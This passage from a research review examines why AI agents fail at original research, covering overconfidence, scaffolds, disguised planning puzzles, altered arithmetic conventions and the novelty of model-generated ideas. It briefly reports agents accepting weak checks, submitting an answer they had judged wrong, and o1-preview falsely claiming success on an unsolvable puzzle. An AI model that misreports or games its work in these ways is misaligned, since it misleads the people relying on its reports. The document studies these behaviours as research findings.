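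Tsui measured the size of the blind spot with planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a minimum for the share of their own errors that they had the ability to catch, since a model may overlook an error in someone else's work for reasons other than ignorance. Still, it seems harder to get models to catch most real mistakes than planted ones.

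In this test, the prompt to reconsider also came only after wrong answers. A model working alone has to decide when to write "Wait", and Huang and colleagues showed that older models lost accuracy when they reconsidered every answer. So the evidence that models have an unused ability to repair errors is better than the evidence that they know when a repair is needed.

### Can an agent tell that it is failing?

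An agent that knew its chances of success could drop a bad approach early or ask for help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models estimate these chances on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance that the first would succeed.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
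|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. All three models discriminated slightly worse after seeing the finished work than before anyone had started. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the work helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting, then raised it to 82% after seeing a tidy but wrong solution.

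The models became more doubtful as they worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. But it fell slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed than in those that failed, so an agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned successful runs as well as failing ones.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every action on an easier set of software tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The difference may come from the prompts, since Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion. For six of the ten models, the final estimates did not separate successes from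 failures significantly better than the first ones did.

The reasoning models in this group were no better at it than the others. This is surprising, since Tsui found that reasoning models had almost no blind spot. Correcting a mistake within a chain of thought and judging how a whole task is going seem to be different skills, and the first is much easier to practise on short problems with known answers.

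Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure within a session. They offered each model nine coding jobs in turn, paying a dollar for a success and charging a dollar for a failure, and chose jobs so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer on average. Some models, including the Claude Sonnets, refused more jobs after failing a few and earned more as a result, but they had become more cautious in general and barely improved at telling which jobs they could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

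The number of steps an agent has taken can predict failure better than the agent's own confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares the two for Qwen2.5 models doing simulated household tasks. Within the same task, the models' step-by-step confidence had a discrimination of about 0.65. Trusting the agent less with each step it took gave 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so the step count helps predict failure even though it ignores what the agent is doing. These models are small and old, and stronger ones may do better.

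Changing the question put to reviewers can also help. When Kaddour and colleagues asked them to hunt for bugs instead of checking that the code was correct, the share of failing solutions they confidently approved fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would drop the new information before it reached the user. The same model could evidently find the fault, but did not when asked to check that the code was correct.

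That doesn't hold for every model. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, though with 100 tasks this difference could be chance. The reviewers could not run the code, which a working agent normally can. But agents that can run checks may still accept weak ones, as they did in 58 of the 64 runs audited in *Into the Unknown*.

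### What two simple scaffolds changed

If agency skills are separable from a model's other abilities, a scaffold of outside software should be able to supply some of them. It can prompt the model to look for bugs, keep a list of untested ideas, or stop a run that has gone on too long.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, give the best-known evidence that scaffolds make little difference. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a limited sample to identify the metals dissolved in it. They paired GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds: ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests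 in one stream of text, and another in which it makes tool requests through a structured interface.

The best agents came close to full marks on the simpler procedural tasks, but every agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's reasoning ability in each domain from a separate set of questions, then fitted a statistical model to the results to find out what predicted success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the statistical model explained, the task's domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

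They also examined how the agents reasoned by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of ReAct runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on, and mark which steps drew on which others. Human experts agreed closely with the labels on a sample of 25 runs.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| Agent obtained evidence and did not use it | 68% |
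| Agent made a claim and did not test it | 53% |
| Agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, an agent trying to identify a molecule fetched a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then ignored the list and guessed. In another, the agent proposed a structure and simulated its spectrum, which showed six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote that its proposal was therefore wrong, but submitted it anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors. This agent had noticed its mistake, so better detection would not have helped. Agents in the shadow evaluations responded to their reviewers' objections in much the same way.

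The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left some evidence unused, not the share of evidence it ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural tasks that agents did best, and was 60% in the hypothesis-driven ones, so some of the unused evidence probably didn't matter. Human scientists also leave results unused, and without their rates it is hard to know how unusual the agents are.

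In one experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed the actions, observations and reasoning from part of an earlier run and had a new agent continue from there. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or metals, or plan chemical syntheses, early steps made no difference, and agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two. The researchers treat this replay as an extreme form of scaffolding and conclude that scaffolds can't repair the underlying reasoning.

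The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The first steps of a simulation may settle which method the agent uses, whereas the first test on an unknown sample usually leaves many possibilities open, so two steps of a good investigation contain less of the answer than two steps of a good simulation. The experiment also showed the agent examples of good work but did not require it to do anything differently. A scaffold that made the agent list every result that conflicted with its hypothesis would be a more direct test.

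### Scaffolds that keep track of evidence

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built a scaffold of that kind. It keeps a tree of the agent's hypotheses and records which experiments support or contradict each one. To propose a new hypothesis, the agent generates four candidates and picks one based on how well it fits the evidence and how much new ground it opens. After each experiment, the model updates its confidence in all the hypotheses. Before the agent submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree and lets it reconsider.

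They tested this on benchmarks including NewtonBench, where the agent has to discover altered laws of physics, such as a changed law of gravity, by choosing experiments and measuring the results. An agent can't recall these laws from its training data because they aren't true.

| Model | ReAct | Best other scaffold tested | Hypothesis tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
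| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

These gains are over the same kind of simple loop that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, since ReAct was one of their two scaffolds. The agent improved more at responding to contrary evidence than at coming up with new ideas. In 243 runs with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the number in which it saw contrary evidence but kept its belief fell from about 38 to 23, while the number in which it explored too narrowly fell only from about 41 to 36.

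The scaffold had an important advantage because every hypothesis in these tasks is a small program. The software can run it on all past experiments to check where its predictions fail, so the agent does not have to notice the conflict itself. In most research, deciding whether a result counts against a hypothesis takes judgement, which the scaffold would have to leave to the model.

The scaffold had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts agents into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by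 OpenAI, which control how much of a long record stays in the model's context. The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

This seems to contradict the 1.5%, but that figure depends on what Ríos-García and colleagues compared. Their models were far apart in ability, while their two scaffolds handled memory identically. A comparison like that would attribute most of the difference in results to the model, and it tells us little about scaffolds that differ more. Both scaffolds appended everything to one growing record and, when it became too long, cut most older messages to 100 characters. Neither could plan in a separate step, summarise its findings or hand work to another agent, and each task allowed only 20 to 40 calls to the model. The researchers acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve, not what is possible. The two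 ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, by contrast, differed in how they managed memory.

The models also differ. GPT-4o is two years older than Astra, and better memory only helps a model that can use what it remembers. The ARC-AGI-3 scores still support a weaker version of the claim that the model matters most. On the foundation's like-for-like measure, better models raised the top score by about 62 points in six months, more than the special harness added. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with its own context management. If so, the standard harness removed something Astra had learned to rely on, and the 37 points reflect that loss as much as any skill the software supplied.

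The tasks probably matter as well. In an interactive environment, an agent with a wrong idea soon finds that its actions don't have the expected effect, but an agent identifying a molecule can explain away a conflicting spectrum and submit its answer with nothing to stop it. A score of 99.9% shows that a capable model with a well-managed memory can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, which counts against the view that models fail whenever they have no close example to follow. Because the tasks differ in this way, the score doesn't show that Astra would handle the conflicting spectrum any better.

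Memory and record-keeping thus look like the parts of agency that software can supply most easily. This fits the earlier finding that models make fewer errors when they see less of their own flawed history. It is harder for software to decide when to start again. Agents in the shadow evaluations could have handed the problem to a fresh subagent, but hardly ever did. A developer could force a restart after three rejected drafts, which might have helped those two projects. But the same rule would discard an approach that needed only a fourth draft, and the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were poor at telling whether an approach should be dropped or just needed another draft.

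## Do models fail when a familiar problem is made unfamiliar?

Researchers can test the narrow-training explanation without seeing the training data by taking a problem that models solve well and changing only its appearance. They replace the words or alter one convention, but keep the logic and the number of steps the same. If the score falls, a need for longer planning can't be the reason, and the model probably relied on the familiar form.

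### One puzzle in three versions

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in automated planning research. Coloured blocks stand on a table, some of them stacked, and a hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of planning tests for language models built around puzzles of this kind. It includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces each term with an unrelated word. A block on top of another "craves" it, a block with nothing on it is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", a block in the hand is in "pain", and an empty hand is "harmony".

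In one puzzle, the blue block sits on the orange block, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. In the Mystery version of the same puzzle, object b craves object c and the goal is for c to crave b, but the same four actions solve both versions.

| Step | Plain version | Mystery version | What the step requires in the Mystery version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | b craves c, province b, harmony |
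| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b | pain b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c | province c, planet c, harmony |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | province b, pain c |

The prompt states all of these rules, so a solver needs no outside knowledge. Feasting b from c ends the harmony but makes c a province. Succumbing b restores the harmony, which allows attacking c. Attacking c puts it in pain, as step 4 requires. A third version uses random strings, so "unstack" becomes "wio5amhq7814n006". All three versions are the same problem to an ordinary planning program, because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

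### What the disguise did to older models

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 when the problems used plain words, one when they used Mystery words and none when they used random strings.

GPT-4's failed Mystery plans weren't close to correct, either. The researchers gave its plans to a conventional planner as a starting point for its search. The planner needed about 16 steps on average from scratch and about 9 when it started from GPT-4's plan for the plain version. Starting from the Mystery plans didn't reduce the number of steps.

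Failing to notice errors wasn't GPT-4's main trouble on the unfamiliar problems. The researchers took 50 plain problems and 50 Mystery problems that GPT-4 had failed and gave it a checking program's feedback on what was wrong with each new attempt, up to 15 times. With that help, GPT-4 solved 41 of the plain problems but only five of the Mystery ones.

Explaining what each word stood for in terms of blocks and a hand didn't help much either. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of Mystery problems when the prompt included this explanation.

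*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a cleaner case, because the researchers had trained the planning model themselves and knew it had never seen the disguised version of Blocksworld. The model produced no valid plans for that version. It tended to write actions from the ordinary version instead of using the new words.

These results fit the narrow-training explanation, but they count against the agency explanation less than they seem to, because planning is itself an agency skill. If GPT-4 had a general planning skill, disguising the problems should have hurt its performance much less. Its near-zero Mystery score therefore suggests that it lacked this skill and solved the plain problems with something narrower. Both explanations fit GPT-4 fairly well, but they differ on what would have improved it.

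OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. They had added a new set of random strings in case the Mystery wording was in o1's training data. The lower score on these may mean that it was, but the prompt format also changed, and long meaningless strings may be harder to keep track of.

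*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar fall, from 94% to 52%, in puzzles about delivering packages by truck and plane. The disguise also led o1-preview to declare 11.5% of solvable random-string Blocksworld problems impossible, a mistake it never made with plain ones.

### How much of the gap remains

The newest results come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and painting floor tiles. The tasks are much harder than PlanBench's, with as many as 477 blocks in Blocksworld. In the disguised versions, random strings replace the names of all actions, objects and relations. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

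| Model | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

By the same measure, o1-preview had lost 62% on PlanBench's much easier problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the disguised tasks nearly equals the 234 scored by Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini failed almost a third of the plain tasks, so the gap isn't small just because it had reached the maximum score.

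Gemini may have recognised the disguised puzzles in some domains. Corrêa and colleagues read its chains of thought and found that it often identified the underlying puzzle from its structure alone. For instance, it worked out that a grid with things to push was Sokoban, a well-known game about pushing boxes. It did this consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four.

When the tasks were disguised, Gemini solved seven fewer in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise. These are small numbers from single attempts, and chance must account for some of the differences, since Gemini solved four more transport tasks in disguise than in plain words. A model can also use a stored pattern without naming it.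 Still, the even split is good evidence that Gemini wasn't just translating the tasks back into puzzles it knew by name.

Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly solved the disguised tasks, but it wrote substantially longer chains of thought for them, and some reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-4 had failed outright on such tasks.

### Changing a convention

Renaming a problem doesn't change its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule or convention in each of 11 tasks but kept the general method of solution. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, though slowly.

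GPT-4 had these scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual form | Changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98% in base 10 | 39% in base 9 |
| Working out what a Python program does | 74% when lists start at item 0 | 25% when they start at item 1 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | 99% with mostly true premises | 83% with premises that contradict common sense |

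Misreading the instructions can't explain much of this. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly gave the next number in base 9 90% of the time and passed about 91% of simple checks on the altered programming language.

The scores in other bases suggest that unfamiliarity caused the errors. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which programmers use, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are closest to ordinary base 10. If difference from base 10 alone had caused the errors, base 16, which needs six extra digits, should have been the hardest.

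But GPT-4 did much better without new training. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 score rose to 88%, closing most of a 60-point gap with its base-10 score, which was 99.9%. Either GPT-4 could already add in base 9 and hadn't used the ability, or it learned most of it from the examples. The second possibility would challenge critics' claim that language models learn too inefficiently from experience, though two-digit addition is a very small thing to learn.

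Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that a model can do some of each. The models they tested are now more than three years old. The planning results suggest that current models would lose less performance on changed tasks, but renaming is different enough from changing a rule that the planning figures can't be applied directly.

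### Changed numbers, stray details and rare answers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested an even smaller change in *GSM-Symbolic*, replacing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates, filled each in 50 ways, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. Gemma2-9B and several other small models scored lower than on the original problems, but GPT-4o's score barely fell.

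For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was at the high end of the range for the variants. The researchers suggest that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Remembering leaked answers would be the crudest form of narrow training. But the 21 results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those had slightly easier numbers than the variants, nearly all the models would have done better on them without any leak. The researchers kept the variants' numbers within a similar range, which makes that explanation less likely.

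Adding an irrelevant detail had a much bigger effect. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls, six of them a little small, and sells 25. That leaves 15, and the size of the six doesn't affect the answer. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses of this kind, scores fell by up to 65%. Including several worked examples of the same question in the prompt did not fix this.

GSM-Symbolic suggests that the training problems contained only the information needed for the answer. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number it finds, a habit that would fail when a problem included an irrelevant number. This is a good case for the narrow-training explanation. It is weaker support for the paper's broader hypothesis that language models can't reason logically at all, especially since GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed.

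*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts such failures from how models are pretrained. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. It should also do better on tasks that are common in its training data than on similar tasks that are rare.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested whether this was still true of o1. Task rarity affected o1 much less than earlier models, but it still had an effect on harder tasks, and o1 used more tokens on rare tasks. The probability of the answer also still affected o1. Gemini also reasoned for longer on disguised planning tasks. In both cases, reasoning training seems to have replaced many of the errors caused by unfamiliarity with longer reasoning.

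### Would people do any better?

People also slow down when a familiar task changes. To play a tune in a new key, a musician may have to recall it in the familiar key and then shift each note, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse on their changed tasks under time pressure. They hypothesise that people can adapt given enough time to reason and revise, but did not test this.

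Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on the plain version of Blocksworld. They gave 50 participants one problem each, and 39 (78%) produced a valid plan. Since 11 people failed with ordinary words, substitutes like "feast" and "succumb" would probably have affected the others too. GPT-4's performance collapsed almost completely on the Mystery version, but without a human score on the same text, we can't tell whether people's performance would have dropped less.

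Disguising a problem can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to training. Ordinary names contain useful information. Anyone who reads that a hand is "holding" a block knows at once that it can't pick up another, while a reader of the Mystery version has to work this out from the rules about pain and harmony. Conventional planners are unaffected by the new names only because they never use what names mean. Base-9 sums can also be harder because they tend to have slightly more digits than base-10 ones.

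One of Wu and colleagues' tests avoids most of this difficulty. They asked models to work out the coordinates of objects from compass directions, on maps with either north and south or east and west swapped. The two swaps are mirror images and equally hard logically, so difficulty can't explain a gap between their scores. GPT-4 scored 98% on the normal map, 71% with north and south swapped, and 23% with east and west swapped. The researchers suggest that it had seen more upside-down maps, because some graphics software measures height from the top of the screen. That may not be the right explanation, since Claude 1.3 had the opposite pattern, scoring 50% with north and south swapped and 71% with east and west swapped.

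Some low scores came from faults in the tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter classed the text as dangerous. In one unsolvable puzzle written in everyday language, o1-preview claimed success by arguing that block a was "on" block c if a was on b and b was on c. The researchers rewrote their unsolvable puzzles in a formal language to rule out that reading. Like the unsolvable river crossings in Apple's puzzle study, these faults are a reason not to treat every failure on an altered problem as a failure of reasoning, but they are much too small to explain why GPT-4 went from solving 210 problems to solving one.

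### What a smaller gap means

A model's performance could drop less on disguised problems because it has become better at reasoning from stated rules, whatever the wording, or because its developers have trained it on disguised problems.

AI companies could easily have trained their models on disguised planning puzzles. A short program can replace the names in a puzzle with random strings and check the answer, so a company could produce millions of them for RL. Mystery Blocksworld had also been public for years by the time Corrêa and colleagues ran their tests. The researchers used new tasks and new strings, so the models could not have remembered the answers, but the models may have been trained on similar puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning, which may or may not have included such puzzles.

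The two possibilities also overlap. A model that practises on three disguised versions of a problem may learn only those three. If it practises on millions of randomly renamed versions, memorising names will not help, and the easiest way to earn reward may be to ignore the names and follow the rules. That would be a general ability, even though it came from broad training on variants.

I think some of the improvement is general. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell no more in the domains it didn't recognise than in those it did, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 in environments that were unfamiliar in more than their vocabulary. But renaming is only one kind of change, and the easiest to practise. If training on variants explains the smaller gap, models should still do badly after changes that nobody has published or trained on. A general ability should make them better at all kinds of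 change at about the same time.

A model that solved problems equally well however they were disguised would still not have shown that it could do novel work. Research often requires a method the researcher didn't start with, but once a model understands the rules of Mystery Blocksworld, it can use the same method that solves the plain puzzle.

*OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity to distinguish three ways that problems can go beyond those in training. Exploratory problems require applying a known method to a harder case. Compositional problems require combining methods learned separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and finding the roots of a polynomial. Transformative problems require a different way of thinking.

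Suppose a model has learned to count possibilities by listing cases, and it is asked how many four-digit codes contain at least one 7. It could count the codes with exactly one 7, then two, three and four, and add the counts. Or it could subtract the 9⁴ = 6,561 codes with no 7 from all 10,000, which gives 3,439. Listing cases works here, but it may take far too long in a larger problem. A model that has learned only that method will then fail, even if it handles reworded problems well.

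The benchmark's creators argue that ordinary mathematics collections mix topics and difficulty levels too freely to show which of these steps a model can take. Disguised planning tasks don't test the third kind of step, because the old method still works on them.

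## Where does originality fail: in having ideas, choosing them or carrying them out?

To do original research, someone has to think of ideas, pick one worth pursuing, and carry it out. Kokotajlo guessed that models fail at the last stage, because a discovery usually takes more sustained work than they could manage. If he was right, a model's first ideas might be as good as a researcher's and still come to nothing. Under the narrow-training explanation, models fail earlier, in the ideas themselves.

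| Explanation | Having ideas | Choosing an idea | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing agency skills | Good first ideas | Sensible choices on paper, but slow to drop one that isn't working | Most failures happen here |
| Narrow training | Ideas close to published work, often repeated | Poor choices, because few training tasks reward picking a good question | Standard experiments go well and unusual ones badly |
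| Inefficient learning method | Ideas limited by what the model knew when training ended | Judgement that doesn't improve from one project to the next | The same mistakes on every project |

In practice the stages overlap, because researchers often get a better idea from an experiment that went wrong. Some studies have separated them by having people take over part of the work.

### Do models have new ideas?

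In 2024, the best evidence suggested that they did. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to propose one project each. All the projects had to be about prompting, meaning better ways to word a model's instructions. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarded the duplicates, and ran a tournament comparing proposals two at a time. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which ones the agent had written.

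The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated the agent's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Taken at face value, this counts against the narrow-training explanation, but the researchers may not have offered their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, whereas the agent's entries were selected from thousands of its attempts. The reviewers also agreed only 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, when guessing would give 50%. They would also judge an old idea to be new if they had never come across it.

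Gupta and Pruthi (2025) examined this last possibility in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by models, most of them from a cheaper version of the same agent, and told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts found 12 documents whose method matched an earlier paper's or borrowed heavily from two or three, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this. The number rises to 18 if claims that nobody could confirm are included. Two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples were among the 12. The closest copies had all passed an automated plagiarism check.

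This supports the narrow-training explanation, which predicts that a model's ideas will stay close to examples it has seen. But the experts didn't examine any human proposals, and people also unknowingly reinvent things, so we can't tell how much worse the models were than people. The experts judged 16 of the 50 documents mostly or completely original.

### How alike are the ideas?

Si and colleagues also found that the agent often repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. To find duplicates, they used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 means that the two lists point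 in the same direction.

That rule may exaggerate the repetition, because each new idea had to differ from every earlier one. Suppose two different ideas on the same narrow topic have a 1% chance of scoring above 0.8. An idea compared with 200 others then has an 87% chance of counting as a duplicate. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, but they had no comparable set of 4,000 human ideas.

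Different companies' models also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same company produced the same nine words. If models are this alike, a research group can't get much more variety by using several of them.

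Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers looked so high because they were compared with a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers as the baseline, but those answers came from different requests, so they shared neither subject nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it is still real, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

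Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, the original study's best-known example. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people might say "river" too.

### Does training remove the variety or hide it?

One suspected cause is training on human preferences, in which raters choose between pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that raters tend to prefer the answer the pretrained model was more likely to produce, even when both are equally correct. Training that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would therefore still push the model towards conventional answers.

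Even a mild preference for typical text can remove a lot of variety. This kind of training usually maximises the raters' score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. Suppose the preference adds α log p to the score of an answer to which the pretrained model gave probability p. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to p^(1 + α/β). If α/β is 2 and the pretrained model compared time to a river 60% of the time, a weaver 30% and a thief 10%, those figures would become about 89%, 11% and 0.4% after training. The numbers are invented, but the rarer an idea is, the larger the share of its probability it loses.

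Verbalized Sampling is the remedy for this diagnosis. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers, each with an estimated probability, and then draws one at random using those probabilities. A request for one joke about coffee tends to produce the most typical joke, whereas a request for five makes the model write out some of the others. The method requires no new training, so if it works, the model must already have been able to produce varied answers.

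The probabilities themselves may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities under the plain request and 78% under Verbalized Sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increases variety, as measured by embeddings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models trained on examples end up more varied than the data they were meant to match, so sameness isn't inevitable after such training.

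These results suggest that models can produce more varied work than they usually do, which counts against the idea that their learning method left them unable to. But variety is easier to get in jokes and metaphors than in research ideas. The agent in the 2024 study had explicit instructions not to repeat itself, but it kept producing ideas that looked like earlier ones.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

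In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the earlier study. People had come up with 19 of the ideas and the agent with 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours and could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the resulting code and short papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

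| Score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, proposal | Researchers' ideas, finished project | Agent's ideas, proposal | Agent's ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on every measure. The agent's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that final difference could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. The study therefore shows that the agent's ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

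People did all the work, so a model's poor agency skills during the project can't explain the drop. Reviewers rated both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless execution can't explain it either. The agent's ideas must have been worse than they looked.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. People reading a proposal often had to assume the method would work, and some wrote that the project would be exciting if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method had barely beaten a simple alternative, or that the comparison left out obvious competing methods. The agent was also worse at planning a project that someone could finish in three months. Six of its ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas did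 not change the conclusions.

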